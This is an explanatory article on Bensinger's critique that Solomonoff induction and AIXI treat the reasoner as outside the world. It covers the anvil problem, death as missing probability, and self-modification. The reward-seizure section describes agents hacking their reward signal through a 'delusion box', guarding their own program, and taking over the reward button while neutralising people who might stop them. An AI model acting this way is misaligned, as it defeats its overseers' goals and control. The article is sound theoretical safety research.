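# Solomonoff Cartesianism: Rob Bensinger's argument that ideal induction leaves the reasoner out of the world

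## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and what makes them Cartesian

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction introduced by Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, but many theorists regard it as the ideal form of learning from experience. In 2000 Marcus Hutter built on it to define AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

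In early 2014, Rob Bensinger argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, titled "Solomonoff Cartesianism", that Solomonoff induction and AIXI would remain flawed even with unlimited computing power, because they place the reasoner outside the world it predicts. Bensinger called such a reasoner Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind acts on the body but is a different kind of thing.

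The post is the fourth of five on naturalized induction, the open problem of defining ideal induction for a reasoner that is a physical part of the world it studies. Such a reasoner would treat itself as "fully embedded in the world it's reasoning about", as Bensinger wrote in *Naturalized Induction* (2020), the index page of the series. The series began in 2013 with *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. *Research Updates* (2014), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed the fourth post as new on 18 March. The fifth, *The Problem with AIXI*, appeared the same day. It is a dialogue in which Bensinger, as "Rob B", is "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments" and adding some new ones. Much of the case against AIXI originated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI.

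### Prediction by weighing programs

Solomonoff induction needs its data as a string of 0s and 1s, which can represent data as varied as a film or a table of share prices. It also needs a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Each program makes the machine print some string, so each amounts to a hypothesis about the source of the data. Before any data arrive, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−l(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

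The coding must ensure that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. This keeps the total weight of all programs to at most 1. Without this condition, the 2ⁿ strings of n bits would contribute a total weight of 1 at every length n, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Some programs print a few digits and then compute forever without printing another, so the combined weight of the string's possible one-digit continuations can be less than the weight of the string itself. Mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a semimeasure.

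As each digit arrives, the inductor removes every program that mispredicted it. The surviving weight after a string x is

M(x) = Σ[p : U(p) begins with x] 2^(−l(p))

where U(p) is what the machine prints when it runs p, and the bracket states which programs the sum covers. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs with a 1 in that place.

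Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The inductor therefore assigns a probability of 8/9 to the next digit being 0 and 1/9 to it being 1. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one holds all the remaining weight. If both programs had predicted the same digit, the odds would have stayed at 8 to 1, because only length sets the odds between programs whose predictions have matched so far.

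The method is best known for a bound on its errors, which has a short proof for sequences that some program prints exactly. Suppose the inductor always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each error then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the shortest program that prints the true sequence, K bits long, always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). The weight can therefore halve at most K times, so the inductor makes at most K errors, however long the sequence runs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant. They also point out that if the shortest program is longer than m bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

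No computable predictor can match this, for a reason Bensinger gives in a note to the post. For any computable predictor A, someone can write a program that runs A at every step and prints whichever digit A rated less likely. A will predict this sequence badly forever, while another computable predictor can get every digit right by running the same program. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because no program can run it. Applying it exactly would require knowing which programs will keep printing and which will never print again, and no general procedure can determine that.

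### From predictor to agent

AIXI adds actions. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts, and a program may read the actions only up to the present step before it prints the present percept. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lightly simplified, the action at step t of a life that ends at step m is

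aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ[p : U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ] 2^(−l(p))

Here a stands for actions, e for percepts and r for the reward in each percept. The second line is Solomonoff's sum again, adding up the weights of all programs that would print these percepts in response to these actions. The first line, read from the right, multiplies the reward still to come in each possible future by the weight of that future. AIXI adds up these products over the last percept, picks the best last action, and works back in the same way to the present. It then takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward. Past actions and percepts are fixed inside ξ, so a program that does not reproduce the past percepts contributes nothing.

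In each cycle, AIXI receives a percept and removes the programs that predicted a different one. Suppose two programs again remain, of 10 and 13 bits, this time as models of a room with two levers, and AIXI looks only one step ahead. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer one predicts 0 for the left lever and 1 for the right. The expected reward is then 8/9 × 0.1, or about 0.09, for the left lever and 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11, for the right. AIXI therefore pulls the right lever, although it will probably get no reward. If the next percept contains a reward of 0, AIXI removes the 13-bit program and pulls the left lever in the next cycle.

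AIXI made that experiment only because its calculation of expected reward favoured it, and different starting weights would have favoured something else. Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of universal machine, which matters little for prediction, can therefore make the agent behave very badly. For any computable policy, they construct a machine whose weights favour a world that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from it, so it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", optimal only with respect to a chosen machine.

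### Why an unbuildable ideal matters

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but Bensinger examines it for a reason he takes from Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. Muehlhauser described how ideas tend to move from informal philosophy to exact mathematics and then to engineering. Solomonoff induction is at the mathematical stage. It gives an exact sense in which a long meteorological account of lightning is simpler than "Thor did it", and it provides a standard for comparing methods that do run. If the standard had a fault, engineers who approximated it more closely would also reproduce the fault more closely.

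Researchers made strong claims for the standard. In 2008 Pankov held that any reasonable computational model of intelligence must turn into AIXI as its resources grow without limit. In 2011 Hutter and a co-author wrote that one could regard the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference as solved, and in 2012 Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). Hutter and four colleagues made a more modest claim in 2011, comparing AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, as a definition of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited. Bensinger's argument also targets this modest claim, since it grants AIXI unlimited computation.

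Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, defends ideals of this kind against doubts that they teach much. He argues that anyone who can write code to solve a problem on a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with infinite computing power, has become less confused about the problem. His example is chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play it, and Claude Shannon later described how an exhaustive search would play it perfectly. A commenter called gjm replied that the comparison makes Solomonoff induction look better than it is. Shannon's full search is enormous but finite, and a cut-down version could have played passable chess on hardware of the time, whereas Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation and even its cut-down versions still need far too much to be practical. This is a fair point about how far the ideal brings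 anyone towards a working machine. Bensinger asks instead whether the ideal would reason well if someone did have the hypercomputer.

### The fixed bridge rule

Earlier in the series, Bensinger defined Cartesianism as the belief that one's own computations have no location in the world. AIXI's dualism lies in its hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds to which it can assign nonzero probability. It has no doctrine about minds, so "belief" is a loose term here.

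Bensinger explains this with two Turing machines, Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent and Everett is everything else. Each has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for its own calculations. Whatever one machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape, and they have no other contact. Alice's hypotheses are all about Everett's program, which produces her input. A single rule connects these hypotheses to her experience: she senses the number n at the next step exactly when Everett's program prints n. Bensinger calls this a bridge rule, a rule that specifies which events in a modelled world count as the reasoner's own experiences. In AIXI it is fixed from the start, and no evidence can change it. Bensinger's remedy would replace it with bridge hypotheses that can be revised.

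Alice can suppose that Everett will send her any computable sequence, but not that Everett will rewrite her work tape. People can easily imagine the equivalent, such as a pill that erases memories, and such interference is an everyday possibility for a physical computer. AIXI's formula has the same gap. It takes the actions as given, to the right of the double bar, and its programs predict only percepts. None of them assigns a probability to AIXI's calculations coming out differently from how the formula defines them.

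Hutter has since accepted the label. He and Wyeth call AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", in the sense that its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating the player. Accepting this description of AIXI does not settle how much harm the boundary between agent and environment does.

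The argument is compatible with AIXI learning a great deal about the machine that runs it. Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis space simulate an entire physical universe, including a robot and the computer inside it, and print whatever the robot's camera registers. Such a program includes a rule for reading sensations off the simulated physics, and evidence can favour it over one that reads them from the wrong place. But AIXI still has no hypothesis on which the machine's states are its own reasoning, so it cannot represent damage to the machine as damage to that reasoning. Early readers of the series objected that humans also start out as intuitive dualists and learn better, and that a good enough predictor might do the same. The disagreement is about whether a detailed model of the hardware can substitute for the missing hypothesis.

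Cartesianism is a separate problem from the better-known objections to Solomonoff's method. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) names two: the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and nobody can compute them. Agreeing on a machine would resolve the first objection and a hypercomputer would resolve the second, but neither would remove the fixed bridge rule. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger writes that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same boundary between agent and environment.

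Uncomputability does cause one of AIXI's failures to represent itself. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this to a world with two such agents, where each faces an environment outside its own hypothesis space.

Bensinger uses "Cartesianism" to mean a pattern of reasoning, which a Solomonoff inductor can show even if it feels nothing. Descartes thought that the mind could exist without the body, but Bensinger's definition doesn't require a belief in immortality, because a Cartesian reasoner might still expect its experiences to end. The anvil problem, the claim that AIXI would destroy its own hardware as an experiment, therefore needs a separate argument.

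A reasoner can also go wrong by drawing too few distinctions. Bensinger's example is TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that made up stories by working out how its characters would act. In one story, an ant slips into a river near his friend, a bird. The bird rescues the ant, and then "gravity drowned". The program could represent involuntary movement only as one character moving another, so it treated the fall as gravity carrying the ant into the water. That put gravity in the river too, where it drowned because it could not swim and had no friends to rescue it.

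A reasoner that treated its own states the way TALE-SPIN treated gravity would mistake them for ordinary objects. It might conclude from a sweet taste that sweetness belongs to things regardless of who tastes them, or try to calculate the angular momentum of the string 000110 in its memory. AIXI makes the opposite mistake. It separates sensations from physical things so strictly that it can't identify any sensation with a physical event. Bensinger would keep the distinction between data and hypotheses, which any reasoner needs, and have the reasoner learn from evidence how the two connect.

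## Can AIXI foresee its own death? The anvil problem

The anvil problem comes from a blog comment by Yudkowsky, which the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* dates to 15 March 2008. He was replying to a reader of his essay "Qualitatively Confused", who had remarked that people could build a working AI from AIXItl if they had enough computing time. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that AIXI and AIXItl would each eventually let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens", since some hypothesis would predict a reward for it. He said neither could conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always win back what it loses. Another reader corrected this last point, noting that some theorems about AIXI's performance need that assumption, but its definition applies equally to worlds with irreversible losses.

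### Bensinger's version

Bensinger calls the fault "immortalism". He imagines engineers who run AIXI on a hypercomputer inside a robot and reward it for scientific exploration. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on the robot's head.

The argument assumes that every program in AIXI's hypothesis space supplies percepts forever. If so, no hypothesis describes the end of AIXI's percepts, and AIXI cannot give that outcome a low value. When it considers the anvil, it can only compare the percepts it might receive afterwards. Some programs predict good ones, so AIXI eventually tries the experiment.

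That last step does not follow from the others. As the two-lever example showed, AIXI experiments only when it calculates that experimenting has the higher expected reward. An agent with no concept of death lacks one reason to avoid the anvil, but it still needs a reason to drop it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was out of the way.

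### Programs that halt

An obvious repair is to let the programs halt. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so it might settle on a program that stops just after the anvil fills the camera's view. Bensinger replies that a halting instruction takes extra bits, which nothing in AIXI's experience could justify.

Suppose that the instruction and the condition that triggers it take 20 bits. The prior odds against the halting program, relative to the program without them, are then 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Both programs predict the same percepts until the anvil lands, so no earlier evidence can change these odds. AIXI therefore assigns death a low probability, but even a low probability can affect its decision. If AIXI expects a reward of 1 at each of the next 10 million steps, a one-in-a-million risk of losing them reduces its expected reward by about 10. It would leave the anvil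 alone unless it expected to gain more than that.

One reader of the post asked for a proof that the halting program is always longer, and another offered one. Given any Turing machine that fits the data and has a HALT state, we can delete that state and redirect every transition that led to it to an arbitrary other state. The new machine has one fewer state and still fits the data, because the old machine never reached HALT while producing them.

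This does prove that the machine with the fewest states never contains a HALT state. But AIXI counts the bits of a program for one particular universal machine, and some universal machines can encode halting in few bits. A program can also stop printing without halting. If a transition is redirected back to the state it came from, without changing the tape or moving the head, the machine repeats that step forever and prints nothing more. The reader's construction can therefore turn a machine that halts after the anvil into a smaller one that keeps running but prints nothing after that point. The two are the same for AIXI, since no further percept arrives in either case.

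### An endless blank

Bensinger similarly claims that a program that predicts AIXI's past percepts and then an endless null input will always be more complex than one that predicts the same past and then garbage.

In the dialogue, AIXI's fictional defender, Xia, offers a counterexample. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor should give a high probability to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, because "subtract 2 until nothing is left" is a short rule. Bensinger's character answers that 2 and 0 are too alike for the comparison to work, and that predicting an end is more like predicting the word PINEAPPLE after a run of numbers. Xia replies that predicting an endless run of zeros would serve as well as predicting an end. Bensinger then argues that a robot's history looks nothing like a countdown. Every run of 0s it has experienced has given way to a 1, and every punishment has stopped,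 so the shortest program that fits this history is very unlikely to predict a permanent blank after the cliff or the anvil.

He also compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast one morning. That person would not conclude that the universe will cease to exist if they try again, and he argues that AIXI would treat its own death as about equally improbable. This is a reasonable argument about probability, but it doesn't support the word "always", because it makes AIXI's expectation of a blank depend on what AIXI has seen.

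Xia also suggests a third symbol, 2, to stand for death. Adding the symbol alone would change nothing, because AIXI would still predict 0s and 1s after the 2, so Xia proposes deleting every program that prints anything else after a 2. Bensinger accepts that this is easy to define, but objects that AIXI would still never strongly expect a 2 after seeing only 0s and 1s.

### Death as missing probability

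Under the standard definition, AIXI does have hypotheses on which its percepts end, contrary to the premise that it has none. Its prior is a semimeasure, which means the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. Bensinger mentions such programs in a note to his post but does not connect them with death. Cole Wyeth made the connection in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. Wyeth wrote that the probability of the percepts stopping does eventually approach zero, but that stopping could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

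Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, developed this reading. They define the probability of death at step t as the missing probability

L = 1 − Σ[eₜ] ν(eₜ | history, aₜ)

where ν is the agent's model of its environment and the sum covers every percept that could come next. If no percept comes, the agent cannot act again, because its policy chooses actions only for histories that end in a percept.

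They then compare this with a world that has a death state. Whenever the original world would have stopped, the new one sends a special percept with a reward of 0 and repeats it forever. Every policy has the same expected reward in both worlds, so an agent that maximises reward behaves the same way in both. Xia's third symbol, with a reward of 0, therefore adds nothing AIXI lacks. One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who answered Bensinger in 2014 had already said informally that there is no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward.

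Death is worth 0, so whether an agent avoids it depends on the range of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment from the start. If AIμ can either collect 0.3 at each of 10 steps or die at once, living is worth 3 and dying 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −7 but leaves dying at 0, so AIμ chooses to die. The same subtraction would not change the choice of an agent with ordinary probabilities, because both options would lose 10. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, since an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

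AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of dying. If one possible world kills it with probability 0.1 at every step, and another is safe but otherwise identical, each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world against the safe one by 0.9. Only AIXI's death could favour the dangerous world, and AIXI cannot learn from that. After 50 steps, even odds fall to 1 to 194. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI in the dangerous world would put its risk of dying at the next step at about 0.05%, when it is really 10%. Only one agent in 194 lives that long in the dangerous world, and each survivor is nearly certain that it is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it actually takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

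This applies only to risks that AIXI takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience fits a deadly cliff and a harmless one equally well, and it can keep believing that the jump would kill it.

These results refute the claim that AIXI cannot represent an end to its percepts, but they don't show that it would connect that end with an anvil. AIμ avoids the cliff because it knows the cliff is deadly, whereas AIXI avoids it if it already gives that possibility enough weight. The proofs don't explain where that weight would come from.

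### Would ordinary physics be shorter?

Bensinger treats death as an extra clause in a program that would otherwise predict continued life. Cyan, a Bayesian statistician who commented on *The Problem with AIXI*, thought he had this backwards. Cyan suggested that after long enough experience, the best programs would be compact models of physics, which would already predict what an anvil does to a computer. A program that predicted AIXI's experience would continue unharmed would need extra bits to exempt one piece of the universe from the general rules.

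Another commenter, itaibn0, pointed out that every useful program must single out that piece of the universe anyway to find AIXI's percepts there. Cyan replied that AIXI could learn this kind of special treatment from evidence, whereas the other kind is false.

Cyan's argument works well against some of the stranger predictions. A program might simulate the laboratory and read AIXI's percepts off certain circuits. When a simulated anvil crushes those circuits, the program needs extra instructions to keep printing a clear picture of the room. Without them, it prints whatever its reading rule finds in the wreckage, which could be zeros, noise or nothing at all. Physics alone therefore does not guarantee that AIXI will predict an end to its percepts. But AIXI may not need to predict one to avoid the anvil. If the blow also destroys the circuit that registers rewards, a forecast of zero rewards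 is enough to deter it.

Commenters also described ways AIXI could gather evidence about damage. In itaibn0's example, AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever someone destroys one machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place, and it could extend the pattern to the loss of all the machines. matheist imagined several AIXItls in a room, each able to read the others' inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the rest would read garbage from it. The simplest program that explained all the machines might treat the observer as one more machine of the same kind. cromulented objected that destroying one machine never ends another's input, so the survivor merely receives a new percept.

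Hutter also expects AIXI to learn about its hardware by observation. According to Wyeth, who discussed the problem with him, Hutter thinks it will not matter in practice, because an agent can watch its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write. The Alignment Forum entry mentions another possible remedy, redefining how AIXI responds to past actions it would not have chosen.

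### Bensinger's answers to Cyan

Bensinger granted that AIXI can simulate a physicist who understands AIXI perfectly, but he replied that it has no hypothesis that identifies AIXI as "me". He argued that AIXI can entertain all physical hypotheses, which are about what the world contains, but not all indexical ones, which are about which part of the world the reasoner is. Even a program that halts describes the end of everything, which Bensinger does not count as a world that continues without AIXI.

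Cyan replied to this last point that AIXI's predictions concern only its input, but the programs that make them can model the whole universe, including times when AIXI is absent. A program could keep simulating the room after it stops printing percepts. Bensinger's point about "me" is harder to answer, since no program represents AIXI's calculation as something a blow could interrupt. But AIXI's decision about the anvil depends on the rewards it expects after the blow, and a program can predict those correctly without containing the idea of "me".

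Bensinger's other answer does bear on the decision. Suppose that AIXI's hypotheses include a program that reasons about damage as well as Bensinger does. AIXI will follow that program only if it has enough weight, which depends only on how short it is and how well it predicts percepts. Bensinger argues that for every such program, there is a simpler one that matches it on all past percepts and then makes wrong predictions about the anvil. An agent that ran every program but never updated their weights would also contain a copy of Bensinger, and would not benefit from it.

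Cyan denies that the simpler rival exists. Bensinger's case for it rests on the halting argument, which shows only that an explicit HALT instruction is unnecessary. Bensinger told Cyan that his own criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually formed one.

### Training by punishment

If AIXI will not work out the danger for itself, its engineers could try to teach it. Xia proposes that a human use a punishment button to lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil or gets too close to the rim of a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid such things without any concept of death.

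Bensinger objects that AIXI would be learning which things its trainers consider dangerous. If it expected them to overlook an unfamiliar threat, it would expect no punishment and take no precautions. A rule to stay away from cliffs would also be useless to a robot that had to rescue climbers.

Small punishments might not deter AIXI either. It could suspect that a great reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and accept a brief penalty to find out. Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit towards the edge, but an agent that takes infinite penalties seriously would give in to any far-fetched threat of one. A finite penalty would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still get, and avoiding it might then determine everything AIXI did.

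The scheme also depends on the trainers deceiving an agent whose main strength is prediction. AIXI would notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and infer that without the hand there would be no punishment. If it ever reached the edge unsupervised, it would receive no punishment, which would confirm the inference.

Another commenter, Peterdjones, thought Bensinger's standard was too high, arguing that pain stops most people, though not all, from doing fatally stupid things, and that a robot that occasionally destroys itself is only a waste of money. Bensinger answered that an AI that needed constant supervision would have trouble outperforming its human supervisors.

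### Scarce data or a bad prior

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's original post, thought that the anvil would endanger any agent that learns by trial and error in a world where some errors are irreversible, and that self-representation had nothing to do with it. In V_V's view, people are born with some of the knowledge that cutting off a finger would be bad, and a robot would need something equivalent. The specialist who had compared death to endless black agreed that any learner, human or not, might drop the anvil before learning that this was harmful. Cyan remarked that without parental precautions, Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed long ago.

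Bensinger accepted the point about children, but replied that mistakes can come from scarce or unrepresentative data or from a biased prior, and that AIXI's designers had promised to eliminate only the second kind. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anyone get hurt, but that mistake disappears with experience. In Bensinger's view, AIXI would still be prone to it after any amount of experience, because its prior rules out or heavily penalises the correct hypothesis.

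The distinction is a good one, but the formal results do not clearly show that AIXI's problem is a biased prior. Its prior does not rule out that its percepts will end. The growing overconfidence that Martin and colleagues describe comes from unrepresentative data, since an agent can only count the occasions it survived. Any Bayesian learner with no other evidence about the danger would make the same mistake.

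People have no direct experience of their own deaths either. Someone who has watched many others die has the same evidence for "everyone dies" as for "everyone dies except me", and rejects the second because it makes an arbitrary exception. Cyan expected this exception to make a program longer, in which case AIXI would reject it too. Bensinger expected that a program in which AIXI dies would need the extra bits instead. Neither wrote out the programs to compare their lengths.

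## Reward seizure and self-modification

An AIXItl that has avoided the anvil will go on to learn about its own hardware. Bensinger gives it only an outward-facing camera, but it can still study its shadow, ram a wall and examine the dent, or find a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. It can then build instruments that make other processes visible, and eventually it discovers the circuit that registers its rewards.

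At first, AIXItl's leading program might predict a reward whenever the trainer presses a button. A program that predicts a reward whenever the reward circuit is in a certain state is equally accurate, as long as only the button changes the circuit. If a stray voltage sets the circuit off, AIXItl discards the button program and keeps the circuit program. It can then expect more reward from setting the circuit directly than from doing anything its trainers want.

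Bensinger calls this "preference solipsism", or having goals that concern only one's own inputs. Unlike dropping the anvil, seizing the reward is not a mistake by the agent's own standards, because AIXI's formula adds up the numbers that arrive on the reward channel regardless of where they come from. AIXI can therefore maximize its reward without producing the scientific discoveries that people wanted.

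This is usually called wireheading, a term Yudkowsky used but now considers misleading. The term alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which electrical stimulation of rodents' brains strongly reinforced whatever they had been doing. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined it for a fictional form of brain stimulation as addictive as a hard drug. Niven's addicts lack self-control and lose sight of their other goals, but AIXI has no other goals, so Bensinger suggests a separate name for the human case, such as "pleasure addiction".

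### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) had already studied the problem in general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They add a "delusion box" to the environment, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. One part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program that the box uses to transform the world's output before passing it to the agent. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that the box exists.

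They compare four agents that choose actions by the same general formula but value different things. The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is an example, programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the reward it would expect if the box existed and it left the box alone. In the case least favourable to tampering, an attempt earns nothing if there is no box, while honest work would have earned 1. Tampering is then worth P, and honest work is worth P·r + (1 − P). Tampering is worth more when

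P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is defined by what it observes. Its reward for success halves with each step of delay. If it can fake the required observations in 3 steps but needs 10 to achieve the goal, a probability of 1 in 128 that the box exists is enough for it to choose the box. The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for correct forecasts, so it programs the box to send it something easy to predict.

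Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it values eliminating hypotheses about its environment and learns nothing about the world behind the box from a signal it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Unlike a human drug user, their reinforcement-learning agent can keep reasoning and receiving information, since it needs to fake only the reward. It also still has a reason to protect its own program. They show that, in a simple case where the environment can overwrite this program, the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for keeping the program intact. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger similarly expects AIXI to take over the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

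AIXI researchers largely accept this criticism. The specialist who had compared death to endless black agreed that AIXI might find that hacking its reward signal is the best policy, "like humans doing drugs". The specialist thought AIXI's trainers could use bad rewards and deception to prevent this, but that this might be very hard to keep up for long. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Hutter and his co-authors write that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, given its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

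### Rewards or induction?

Xia objects that reward learning and Solomonoff induction are separate issues, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box argument supports her. The argument works for any prior that lets the agent become confident enough that the box exists, and it doesn't depend on where the agent believes its own thinking takes place. A reasoner that knew it was a physical computer but cared only about its reward signal would also use the box.

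Alex Mennen had shown how to change the goals and keep the induction. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Mennen moves AIXI's sum of rewards inside the sum over programs and replaces it with a function u:

aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] Σ[p : U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ] u(p, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−l(p))

The weights are still Solomonoff's, but u depends on the program p that runs the world and on the agent's actions, not on what the agent perceives. Suppose a cleaning robot could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. This would satisfy a goal defined over camera images. In Mennen's version, u depends on the room that p simulates, including the dirt behind the photograph. An earlier variant by another LessWrong contributor, Anja, defined the goal over the whole history of actions and observations. Its designers could penalise actions that looked like tampering, but the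 agent would exploit any they missed.

Mennen's function is easy to write into a formula but hard to specify. Commenters on *The Problem with AIXI* asked how anyone would assign a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine, or tie an agent's goals to the world when the agent has only its perceptions. Bill Hibbard, who also proposed goals defined over a model of the environment, acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the model must be accurate. He adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

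Bensinger expected Mennen's approach to make reward seizure more tractable, but Mennen's agent would still be Cartesian because its programs have the same fixed boundary as AIXI's. Bensinger also concedes that reward seizure and Cartesianism can each occur without the other, so reward seizure cannot count as evidence against Solomonoff induction. The commenter jimrandomh thought that an agent with goals about a world-model could find itself in the model, which would eliminate the self-modelling problem, but this would work only if the model could contain the agent.

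### Why neither agent can model itself exactly

Since AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, no amount of evidence could convince it that AIXI exists. Hutter's AIXItl is computable, so it looks more promising. It searches for proofs to select the best decision-making program among those that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. There are about 2^l candidates, so running them all takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. For l = 1000, this exceeds 10^300, which is finite but far too many steps to run in practice.

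AIXItl therefore takes far longer per cycle than the t steps it allows each candidate, which puts it outside its own limits. Bensinger's reason is instead that AIXItl is longer than l bits, but this is less secure, because a program that works through every string of 1000 bits can itself be quite short.

An exact self-model may be more than an agent needs. The specialist doubted that any agent, human or not, could fully understand itself, and Xia points out that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. Bensinger accepts that AIXItl could simulate parts of itself, but objects that it would not apply what it learned about other machines to itself. People who have never taken a hallucinogen can infer roughly what it would do to them by watching its effects on others. He argues that if two physically identical AIXIs met, neither could draw that kind of inference from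 the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the formal gap with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that use the same devices.

### Would a Cartesian agent improve itself?

Bensinger's third objection is that AIXI and its approximations will tend not to improve themselves, even if someone fixes the anvil and reward problems. AIXI might learn that a computer connects it to the world, but it would treat this computer as a giant pineal gland, the organ through which Descartes thought the soul moved the body.

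A commenter, dankane, imagined that AIXI discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own, and tests the connection by making a trivial modification. Bensinger answered that AIXI could learn how BRAIN worked and how to improve it, but that BRAIN would "always be just a tool", like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. The commenter replied that AIXI would still have reason to be careful with BRAIN, because destroying it would stop AIXI's actions from affecting its inputs.

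AIXI might look after its hardware as a tool for that reason and still see no benefit in making it think better. In AIXI's formula, every future action is the one that maximises expected reward, whatever has happened to the hardware by then. Suppose a faster processor would raise an approximate agent's average reward from 0.5 to 0.8 over the next 1,000 steps, a gain of 300. If the agent plans as AIXI does, it assumes it will choose the best actions with either processor, so it calculates a gain of 0 and would not give up any reward for the upgrade.

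Bensinger aims this criticism at the AIXI-like machines that engineers might build, whose choices would improve with more computing power. It does not apply to AIXI itself. The specialist noted that a chip that can compute the uncomputable needs no upgrade, and that AIXI could easily upgrade the rest of its robot.

The same assumption affects whether AIXItl would protect itself from damage. Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, argued in the discussion of his post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (2014) that AIXItl "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. In the post, he considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own program so that it could rewrite itself. After one step, the program might no longer be AIXItl, in which case the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. One commenter proposed running each program that AIXItl wrote and then restoring AIXItl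 from a backup. AIXItl could then write code without permanently replacing itself, but the commenter admitted that it would not control the backup or understand that it could die.

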